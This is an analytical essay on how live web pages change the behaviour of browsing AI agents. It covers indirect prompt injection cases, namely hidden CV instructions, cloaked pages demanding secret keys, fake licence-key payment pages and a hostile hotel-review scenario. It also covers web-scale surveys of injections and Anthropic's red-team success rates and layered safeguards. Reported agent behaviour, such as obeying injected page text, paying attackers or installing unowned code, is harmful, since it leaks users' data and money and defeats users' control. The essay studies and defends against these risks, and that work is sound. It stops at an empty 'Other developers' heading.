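# Live web content as an uncontrolled operating environment for AI agents that browse

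## How web pages change the behaviour of an unchanged model

A browsing agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, filling in forms, buying things and sending messages. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one, usually as part of a web browser or as an extension to it. Developers test these agents before release, but in use the agents read live pages, fetched from their sites at that moment. Strangers write those pages and can change them, so an agent can behave differently from one day to the next even though its developer has changed nothing. Anyone arguing that such an agent is safe has to account for this.

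### The loop

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for programmers who build browsing agents, gives the example of a user who asks the model to open a documentation site and find out how to get started. The model cannot open pages itself, so it replies with two requests, one to load the address and one to read the page. The programmer's software carries out both in a real browser and returns a plain-text list of what is on the page, such as a link labelled "Getting started", a search box and a button, each with a reference number. The software adds this list to the model's context, which already contains the user's request and is the text from which the model computes its next output. The model then picks an action, such as clicking the "Getting started" link. The browser loads the next page, the software adds that page's text to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model answers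 in words instead of requesting another action.

Some agents work from screenshots. With the software described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model receives a screenshot and returns the coordinates to click. For these and other agents, whatever the site supplies becomes input for later steps.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, put this formally: the agent's next action depends on the task, on what it now observes, and on the record of its earlier observations and actions. With the parts that the developer supplies written out, that comes to

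*next action = f(weights, instructions, tools; pages read so far, actions taken so far)*

A fixed model is one whose learned weights do not change between the test and the use in question. A careful developer can hold the instructions and the tools constant too. The pages stay free to vary. (So does chance, since models usually pick somewhat at random among likely outputs.)

Cherep and colleagues tested how much a shop's web pages affect an agent's choices by using software to edit the pages before the agent saw them. The agent had two products open in two tabs and had to put one in the cart. In some trials the researchers added a single line under one product's title, for instance that it was a best seller. They also measured the effects of price, rating and order. They ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials. People who faced the same choices shifted by 9.9 percentage points in response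 to an added line and by 9.4 points in response to a lower price. Across the same kinds of cue, some of the agents' shifts exceeded 90 points. The human figures come from only thirty participants, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the gap is wide enough to show that the agents were more easily swayed. The added lines were of a kind that shops display every day, and none was an attack.

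In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how a product's position on the page affects what AI agents buy. Their mock shop showed models eight products in two rows of four, with the positions randomised and the prompt kept identical. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle ones. They estimate that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would be almost nine times as likely to buy the one at the top left as the one at the bottom right. An instruction to ignore position made no significant difference. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well behave differently, but a shop can still change what an unchanged agent buys by rearranging its page.

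### Text to read and text to obey

A best-seller label only tilts an agent's choice, but page text can also contain orders. Indirect prompt injection means putting text into content that an agent will read, so that the agent obeys that text instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system may comply.

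Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that it never runs the text. A language model has no separate input for such text. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes a likely next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

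Developers label each part of the sequence as coming from the user, from a tool such as the browser, or from the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels determine how the model represents the text internally. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activations which label enclosed a piece of text. They used identical text under every label, so the probe could learn only the label's effect on the activations. Then they took a short conversation about gardening, which included the model's reasoning, and wrapped all of it in the user's label. The style of the reasoning passages outweighed the label, and the probe still classed them as the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text.

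The researchers hid a command in a web page telling the agent to upload a private file. On its own, the command worked in at most 2% of attempts on every model except one, where it worked in 26%. When they added fabricated reasoning written in the target model's style, it worked in 56 to 70% of attempts. When they reworded such fabrications in a different style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording test is stronger evidence than the detailed probe work, because the effect of rewording held on all the models they tested, while the probe work centred on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b.

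Resistance to injections has improved a good deal. Anthropic trains its models against them and adds checks outside the model that screen incoming pages and outgoing actions. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) reports that almost none of Anthropic's current test attacks get past this combination. How much this result shows depends on why the attacks fail. A model would ignore any order in page text, however phrased, if it recognised the text as page text, but recognising familiar attacks protects it only from attacks that resemble them. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks, since human testers who keep revising their attacks still break models with near-perfect benchmark scores. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and delimiters as useful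 engineering but not a hard security boundary.

### Who can change what the agent reads

A site's owner can change the text that an agent reads, and on a marketplace so can every seller. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes a study by Kawin Ethayarajh and Giulio Frey of more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the information in those listings that language models could use rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest rise possible. It jumped again in 2024, when ChatGPT began to search live listings. Some sellers may have been writing for AI on purpose and others copying successful rivals, but either way the text that agents read changed.

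Advertisers can change what a browsing agent reads, because an advertisement often sits in a frame that another company's server fills. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven AI browsers in early 2026 and found that four (ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet) read the contents of such frames. All seven read text on the main page that the user had not scrolled to. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that a page's code hides from view.

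Commenters and reviewers can also add text to a page whose owner is honest. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* lists embedded documents, scripts that load with the page, and email senders as other sources. An email can contain white text on a white background, which an agent can read but its user cannot see.

A server can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, explains that agents are easy to detect because many identify themselves and others can be recognised by their automation software or network address. Zychlinski built a site that showed people ordinary technical documentation but showed agents a demand for a secret key from the user's machine. Cursor, a coding assistant, complied with each of the three models it was tested on. This was one small test, but the attack takes little skill.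 The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company SPLX had devised a version targeting the ChatGPT and Perplexity crawlers that relied on a trivial check of how the visitor identifies itself.

Sites can have harmless reasons for serving agents a separate version of a page. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026) describes a feature that lets sites on the company's network have their pages converted to a simpler text format whenever an AI system asks for it. Whatever the reason for the separate version, a tester who opens a page to see what the agent saw may be looking at something else. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that every browser they tested gave its agent the page as personalised for the user, so the same agent may receive different text for different users.

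### A case for a booking agent

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its assurance boundary separates what the case makes claims about from what it only assumes.

Suppose a company runs an agent that books hotels for its staff. The agent's safety case claims that it will not spend more than £200 a night and will not give an employee's passport number to anyone except the hotel. The evidence is a thousand trial bookings on copies of three booking sites, plus a payment card that the bank declines above the limit. The case covers the model version, the company's instructions, the agent's tools and the card. It also depends on assumptions outside that scope, perhaps not even written down, that the booking sites still work like the copies, that their prices and dates are true, and that nobody has left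 text for AI agents in a hotel's reviews.

Suppose the safety case for a booking agent claims that the agent will stay within a spending limit and will not give a guest's passport number to unrelated sites. Someone then posts a review telling AI agents to confirm each reservation by entering the guest's passport number on another site. The spending claim still holds, because the bank enforces the limit whatever the review contains. The passport claim was based on trial bookings, none of which included a review like this one. The agent may still refuse, but the safety case no longer provides a reason to expect that.

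### Management of change

Chemical plants have a rule, called management of change, for changes that make a system different from the one that was tested. Under this rule, people review a change for hazards before they make it. The American version dates from OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a federal workplace safety regulation that aims to prevent chemical accidents or limit their consequences. The current text is in paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, available in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the government updates continuously.

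Under that paragraph, the employer must have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. The one exception is a "replacement in kind", which the regulation defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can therefore swap a worn valve without a review only if the new valve meets the specification.

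Before the change, the procedures must ensure that someone has addressed its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time it needs, and the authorisation it requires. The regulation does not name an approver, so each employer decides in its own procedures who may authorise a change. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. If the change alters the operating procedures or the plant's safety information (such as its chemicals, equipment, and safe temperatures and pressures), the employer must update those documents.

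Reviews can cover more than changes to pipes and valves. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which some mergers, staffing changes and budget revisions may call for one. All of these are still decisions the employer makes.

For a browsing agent, the developer who trains the model and the operator who deploys it take the employer's place. A new model version, rewritten instructions or an extra tool would rightly trigger a review under a rule of this kind. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred products in the bottom row, while the official release preferred those in the top row. But a shop that moves a product from one row to the other can also change what the agent buys, even though the developer and operator have changed nothing. Nobody has proposed a change for them to review, and they typically cannot review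 it in advance because the agent first encounters the new page by reading it. The exception for replacements in kind does not apply either, since neither company holds a design specification for somebody else's website.

Chemical plants also take in materials that other people make, and the same regulation requires their operating procedures to cover quality control for raw materials. Anthropic's screening of pages before the model acts on them is a fair equivalent, except that a chemist who samples a delivery knows what it should contain. An agent visits a page because its user does not know what is on it, so a screener can look for signs of attack but has no specification to check the rest of the page against.

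Periodic checks work little better because web pages can change many times between them. The regulation also provides for revalidation, which means checking again that a safety analysis still holds after something has changed, but it allows up to five years between checks, while a shop can change its prices several times in a day.

Web pages can change an unchanged model's behaviour in three ways. First, someone may write a page to manipulate agents. Second, pages about the model, its past outputs and its maker may accumulate on the web, and the model may be influenced by them when it searches to answer a question. Third, the world may change after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A familiar site may then have a new layout, or the year may be different, without anyone targeting the agent.

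## Google's search of the public web for text aimed at AI agents

Researchers have often shown in laboratory tests that a hostile web page can take over an agent. For a long time, evidence of how many such pages existed outside the laboratory consisted mostly of anecdotes, such as reports of CVs with hidden instructions to hire the candidate. In April 2026 Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search of the public web for indirect prompt injections.

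### Three stages

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. Most are static pages such as blogs and forums, including their reader comments. Anyone can repeat a search on the same snapshot and compare the results with those from earlier months.

In the first stage, software picked out pages containing well-known attack phrases, such as those telling an AI to disregard its instructions. Most of the hits were harmless, because phrase matching cannot distinguish an attack from a research paper, security blog or piece of teaching material that quotes one. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a request that AI agents not obey the commands printed below it.

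Gemini, Google's own model, then read the candidates and judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding document. For example, an instruction to an AI would look out of place in the footer of a shop's website but not in a tutorial on prompt injection. Finally, people reviewed the results. Google doesn't report how many pages passed each stage or how many real injections Gemini wrongly discarded, so the search is better evidence of what kinds of injection exist than of how many there are.

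### What the authors of the text wanted

Many of the injections were pranks. One site's code contained invisible instructions for agents to change their conversational tone. Other site owners wanted to guide AI summaries of their pages, for example by having the AI add relevant context for readers. Google counts this as benign, but notes that the same method could add misinformation or send readers to another site.

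Some businesses used injections for search promotion, trying to make AI assistants recommend them over their rivals. One of the more elaborate examples seemed to come from automated marketing software. Owners who wanted to deter agents mostly told them not to crawl the site, though one tried to lure them to a page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their resources.

Google found few injections aimed at stealing data, and the example it gave was a site author's experiment. Several sites contained commands that would delete all the files on a user's machine if an agent ran them, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Security researchers had published working methods for data theft in 2025, but Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

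Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence of growth because Google does not give the starting count or say whether it corrected for differences in snapshot size. A rise from 25 pages to 33, for example, would be a 32% increase but could easily be chance. Google also expects growth because agents are becoming more capable, and so more worth attacking, while attackers can use AI to automate their own work.

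### Counts

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the count that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites), for 3,963 phrases. They then checked the matches, partly by grouping similar ones and partly by hand. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, which fits Google's experience. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million, and those pages were on only 285 hosts.

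To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added pages they found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The combined set has 15,387 injections, some with more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense or excessive text | 8,469 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 |
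| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run harmful commands, such as deleting a database | 157 |
| Steal data | 13 |

This agrees with Google's finding of much mischief and self-defence and very little theft. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl set. Comments and other user contributions accounted for 220 of the 12,075, so an injection like the hostile hotel review in the booking agent example would be rare. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, although job boards and shops had higher rates even near the top of the popularity ranking.

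Many of the injections had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the October 2025 pages in the Internet Archive and found that 66% of the available copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. But when the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026 to test whether human visitors could see the injected text, it was gone in about a third of the cases.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a newer scan, done for the security company Signals Corps, of the HTTP headers in 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before a page. Browsers do not display them, but an agent's software may pass them to the model. The scan found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites, and nearly all of them pointed to another resource, such as a file describing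 the site for language models. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, 22 of them pranks. Signals Corps also read such description files from 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two. These results show no sign of widespread attacks by the autumn of 2026, but they leave out the pages themselves, so they neither confirm nor contradict Google's upward trend.

All these counts weight every archived page equally, but an agent visits the pages that its task and search results lead it to. One hostile page at the top of a popular search can matter more than a thousand that nobody opens. The chance of meeting an injection on a given visit could therefore be well above or well below eight in a million, and the expected harm also depends on how often the attacks work.

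### Pages after money

Security companies have found individual pages with more serious aims than most of those in the archive. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. The attacker had hidden them in different ways, so that one might get through where others failed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this trick had worked on a checker in real use. In its monitoring data it also found a page meant to make an agent buy a subscription and others with commands to destroy data.

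Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns. In the first, the attacker built a site that looked like documentation for a Python programming library and filled it with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for that library. A coding agent looking for help with the library would find the site, where hidden text said that buying a $3 licence key would fix an error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet, and the site would then produce a fake key. The page offered human developers the same worthless purchase. Zscaler traced ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub to the attacker, each linked to a similar website. Their names suggest bait for agents with many kinds of tasks, including restaurant bookings and visa applications.

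The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site and rank it first. Zscaler tested both campaigns on its own agent with 26 different models. Four models made the payment, and two classified the fake DeBank site as genuine in at least one set-up. No model made this mistake when Zscaler included the real DeBank site for comparison.

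It is unclear whether anyone's agent has paid. The wallet had received payments, but SC Media reported that none were for the small amount the site requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. In the booking example, the bank would not stop such a charge, because it declines only amounts above the card's £200 limit.

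Other reports from 2026 also describe attackers with practical aims. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* summarises ten live examples that researchers at X-Labs verified, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal access keys. Several sites shared templates, which suggests that some attackers reuse one another's work or run more than one site. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. These reports make it hard to dismiss hostile pages as pranks, but they cannot show how common such pages are, because security companies look for threats and publish the striking ones.

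### What a search for known phrases misses

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and three of their colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts hostile content by the part of an agent's operation that it targets.

| Target | What an attacker does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Hides orders in page code, images or formatting that people do not see |
| Reasoning | Tilts the agent's conclusions with slanted or authoritative wording, or spreads stories about the model's own character |
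| Memory and learning | Plants false records that the agent retrieves later, perhaps in another session |
| Action | Gives orders to leak data, drop safety rules or start further agents |
| Groups of agents | Sends a signal that makes many similar agents do the same thing at once |
| Human overseer | Uses the agent's output to exploit the biases of the person supervising it |

The Google search looked for explicit orders, so it mainly covers attacks on perception and action. An attack on reasoning need not contain an order. Cherep and colleagues shifted agents' choices by adding a best-seller label, and a dishonest shop could do the same in words that honest shops use. A false record meant for an agent's memory can also look like any other statement of fact. Franklin and colleagues also describe attackers splitting an instruction into harmless-looking pieces that take effect only when several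 agents combine them.

The evidence for the six classes is uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing that every type has a documented proof of concept, but the paper itself describes the attacks on groups of agents and on human overseers as more theoretical than the others. A search that found no examples of those two classes would be weak evidence for or against them.

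Searching by phrase also skews the results towards familiar attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections directly told the AI to replace its task and that 54 templates covered 95% of cases. But they had searched for familiar phrases, so they were bound to find mostly familiar attacks, and a defence that recognises those templates might not block most attacks. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound and note that it misses injections in images and many in languages other than English.

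Some agents take unsafe actions on pages that contain no wording meant to trick them. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that documentation on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many AI agents installed automatically. A phrase search can't distinguish references to unsafe software from references to safe software.

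Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, which rules out most major social media. People have found injections on social media, which Google has left for a separate study. A browsing agent that works inside its user's accounts reads pages behind a login. Scripts can also assemble hostile text after a page has loaded, as they did on the military-glasses page, and a scanner that reads only the original page code will miss it.

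Pages shown only to agents are the hardest to count, because the crawler that builds the archive receives a clean version. Zychlinski notes that a server can also recognise the network addresses of security companies and send them harmless content. The server would have to tell an AI agent from an ordinary crawler, which appears feasible. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier that separated agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy, using the timing and technical details of their requests and their behaviour on the page. The researchers built it to help sites block unwanted scraping and tested only six agent frameworks on their own site, so accuracy on the open web may be lower. In Andrews's scan, 136 sites already sent a header recording that they had classified the visitor as an AI bot.

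Andrews advises companies to check important sites while identifying themselves as an agent. This works if the server looks only at the visitor's stated identity. If the server also examines network addresses or behaviour, a company would have to send the real agent from its usual network, and would learn only what the server sent it on that visit.

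## Anthropic's tests of hostile pages against its browser agents, 2025 to 2026

Counts of hostile pages help estimate how often an agent will meet an attack. The harm also depends on how often an attack works once the agent has read it, which a developer can measure by building hostile pages and sending its own agent to them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can be counted by attempt, as the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, or by scenario, as the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works.

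Since 2025, Anthropic has published figures on how often attacks from hostile pages succeed against its browser agents. With its best safeguards on (checks outside the model), the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 1.4% in November 2025 to zero in July 2026. The models and safeguards improved in that time, but the test also changed.

### November 2025: an automated attacker

For the November test, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, a program that revised its attacks after seeing how the system responded. It tried and combined many injection techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, which is fair because an agent that never opens a hostile page hasn't been tested against it.

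Anthropic tested each of four models in three set-ups: alone, with the Chrome extension's launch safeguards, and with improved safeguards. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the four, succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the launch safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The launch safeguards therefore had very little effect, and most of the reduction came from the improved ones. With the improved safeguards, the rates for all four models were between 1.4% and 2.4%, so the choice of model made little difference.

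Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a 1.4% rate means about 30 to 45 successful attacks. Anthropic wrote at the time that a 1% rate was still a meaningful risk and that the problem was far from solved.

### July 2026: professional attackers

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test with 129 environments, none of them used in training. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, supplied the attacks. Each model faced 10 attempts per environment, or 1,290 in all. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack, either in a screenshot or in the page's text. A program in each environment checked whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction.

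Anthropic tested the models in Claude Cowork, a product whose agent can use a browser. It tested them both without safeguards and in "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards, which checks incoming pages and outgoing actions. The results below are for models using extended thinking, which write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | No safeguards, by attempt | No safeguards, by scenario | Auto mode, by attempt | Auto mode, by scenario |
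|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

More capable models are evidently not always more resistant to injection. Mythos 5 was among Anthropic's most capable models, but without safeguards it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line, did best. More reasoning did not reliably help either. Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack with extended thinking than without it (31.5% against 17.8%), and the setting made little difference for Opus 5.

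Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times. These successes came from only 11 of the 129 scenarios, whereas a random spread would have reached about 40. Opus 5 resisted every attempt in the other 118 scenarios, but in those 11 the attacks worked more than four times in ten on average. The overall rate therefore understates the risk from an attacker who has found one of these pages and can show it to thousands of agents.

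### Why the two tests do not form a trend

The figures for models without safeguards are 8.0% for Opus 4.5, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. They aren't comparable, because the tests differ in nearly everything that affects the rate. Opus 4.8 may still have been weaker than Opus 4.5, but confirming that would require testing both under the same conditions.

The drop from 1.4% to zero is between tests of different defences under different attacks. The November attacker was software that recombined known techniques, while the July attacks came from professionals. Anthropic had written in November that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. The number of attempts also fell from 100 per environment to 10, and attackers do better when they can keep trying. The product changed from the Chrome extension to Cowork, and the safeguards changed too.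 Those that Anthropic described in November scan incoming content, whereas auto mode also blocks actions.

The same model can score differently in successive tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a browser test of 110 environments. Opus 5 without safeguards scored 2.09% on that test, compared with 3.70% in July.

Comparisons within one test are much safer, since every model is tested on the same pages. In the July results, Opus 5 was far harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, and auto mode stopped nearly every attack that got past either model. The best evidence for the safeguards comes from the weaker models, because so few attacks got past Opus 5 for the safeguards to stop. Auto mode cut the number of broken scenarios from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5, drops far too large to be luck.

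### What zero out of 129 rules out

Zero successes in a test do not mean a success rate of zero. Let *p* be the true chance that an attacker breaks a scenario of this kind within ten attempts. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that all 129 hold is

*(1 − p)¹²⁹*

When *p* is tiny, a clean result is what one would expect. As *p* grows, a clean result becomes surprising, and the conventional cut-off is the point where it would happen only one time in twenty. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

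*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023*

This is the 95% upper bound: a true rate above about 2.3% would have produced at least one failure in more than nineteen tests out of twenty. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

The same formula doesn't suit the 1,290 individual attempts, because it assumes that the outcome of one attempt carries no information about the next. The ten attempts in a scenario share a page and a task, and the clustering of Opus 5's failures without safeguards shows how much that matters. Treating the attempts as independent would give a bound of about 0.23%, ten times lower than the bound from 129 scenarios, but this is too low. If all ten attempts in a scenario always had the same outcome, 1,290 attempts would hold no more information than 129, and the bound on the rate by attempt would be 2.3%. The right figure lies somewhere between 0.23% and 2.3%.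 A test with no failures can't narrow that range, because measuring how failures cluster requires some failures.

Opus 4.8 in auto mode failed in one of the 129 environments, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6% on its failure rate. Opus 5 failed in none, but a difference of one failure is too small to show that it is the safer model with safeguards on. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures, but they faced the same 129 environments, so adding their results to Opus 5's does not triple the sample.

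Pushing the bound below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a failure, and below 0.01% about 30,000. Tests of that size are unlikely because good attacks written by professionals are expensive. Yet rates that small matter at the scale of the web. If 100,000 agents read an advertisement carrying an injection that succeeds 0.1% of the time, it would hijack about 100 of them.

The 129 scenarios were not a random sample of the attacks that the agent will meet in use, although all of this arithmetic treats them as one. Most injections that researchers have found on the public web are pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away, and are much cruder than a professional's work, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for ordinary browsing. It does not apply to an attack that someone designs next year with access to Opus 5.

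### Attackers who move second

Attackers can study a defence after its developer releases it, a problem Nasr and colleagues (2025) named in the title of their paper, *The attacker moves second*. The researchers took 12 published defences against injections and similar attacks, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and tuned their attacks to each one. The tuned attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original evaluations had tested the defences against attacks that already existed.

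Anthropic cites the paper in both system cards and agrees that fixed sets of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. It is less clear how far Anthropic's own browser test avoids this problem. In July Anthropic called the test adaptive. In September it dropped the word and explained that the attacks were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied to the newer ones, so nobody revised them based on how Fable 5.1 responded. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 failed in 2.64% of attempts and 10 of 110 scenarios. In auto mode it failed in none. The auto mode result has an upper bound of about 2.7% and applies to attacks tuned to a different model.

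Anthropic's coding tests give some idea of what a better attacker can do. They use Shade, an automated attacker built by the AI security company Gray Swan. Shade learns from its earlier attempts and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In July, 0.56% of its attempts worked on Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. That version broke all 40 scenarios, and 90.93% of its attempts worked on Opus 5. A check on incoming content lowered the success rate per attempt to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios.

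The September tests also differed from July's in that some requests went to an older model. Almost all of the jump still came from the change in attacker, because the original version of Shade reached just 2.68% when run again under the September conditions.

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test, not a forecast. The attacker trains on the same scenarios in which it is then tested. Anthropic's general argument about such tests is that real attackers do not know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. This is partly right. A criminal who leaves a hostile review for hotel-booking agents does not know what instructions a particular company has given its agent. But anyone can buy access to the same model and product, rehearse on a private account for as long as it takes, and publish only the page that works. Anthropic might notice the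 rehearsal, but the victim would see only one attempt.

The 90.93% figure can't be applied to browsing, either. Gray Swan built the stronger attacker for coding environments, and the runs did not include auto mode's check on outgoing actions. Results have differed sharply between settings before. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards.

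### Two layers of safeguards

Auto mode consists of two checks. The first, which Anthropic calls a prompt injection probe, inspects whatever a tool returns, such as the text of a page, before the model acts on it, and flags content that looks like an injected instruction. The second is a classifier that blocks the model's next action if it looks dangerous. In the booking example, the probe might flag the hostile hotel review. If the probe missed it and the model followed the review's instructions, the classifier might still stop the agent from submitting the passport number.

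Anthropic states that the layers fail independently because one acts on data coming in and the other on actions going out. If their failures were statistically independent, the chance of an attack passing both would be the product of the chances of passing each. For example, if each layer missed 5% of attacks, the two together would miss 0.25%, or one in 400. If both layers missed the same attacks, they would together miss 5%, the same as one layer alone.

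The probe and the classifier are independent only if an attack that gets past the probe is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier. Placing them at different points does not establish this, and some attacks make it doubtful. Zscaler found a fake documentation page that asked coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. The request reads like normal documentation and the payment looks like a normal purchase, which helps the attack get past both checks. Training both checks on the same library of attacks could have a similar effect, because an attack unlike anything in the library would be new to both.

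The coding tests contain a hint that defences overlap, in this case the probes and the model's own resistance. If the two worked independently, the probes would stop about the same share of successful attacks whichever model they protected. Against the stronger Shade attacker, they cut the success rate by four-fifths on Opus 5 (from 90.93% to 18.21%) but by only one-fifth on Sonnet 5 (from 19.47% to 15.76%). The probes seem to have missed most of the attacks that could beat Sonnet 5, the more resistant model. The attacker ran separately in each set-up, so the comparison is loose, but it is some evidence against assuming that each extra layer cuts the success rate by a fixed proportion.

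A direct test for browsers would run the same attacks with the probe alone, with the classifier alone, and with both. Of these, Anthropic gives only the combined result for browsing in the July and September cards. Cowork always runs the probes, so the figures without safeguards don't apply to any Cowork user, and the zeros apply only to those who have auto mode switched on. Neither card gives a browser figure for Cowork with auto mode off.

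A safeguard against misuse can also make an agent more vulnerable to hostile pages. When Fable 5.1's classifiers detect possible misuse in hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. In the September browser test without injection safeguards, 11% of attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, and these accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with fewer than 1% of those without one. The only attack that got through auto mode in that test also succeeded against Opus 4.8, after Fable 5 had fallen back to it. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand, found that all were in low-severity scenarios, and is working on the problem.

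This complicates an assurance case because a company may believe it has deployed one fixed model when it has deployed three, with a classifier choosing between them. Page text is part of what the model receives with each request, so a page can probably trigger the classifier and influence which model reads it.

### Other developers

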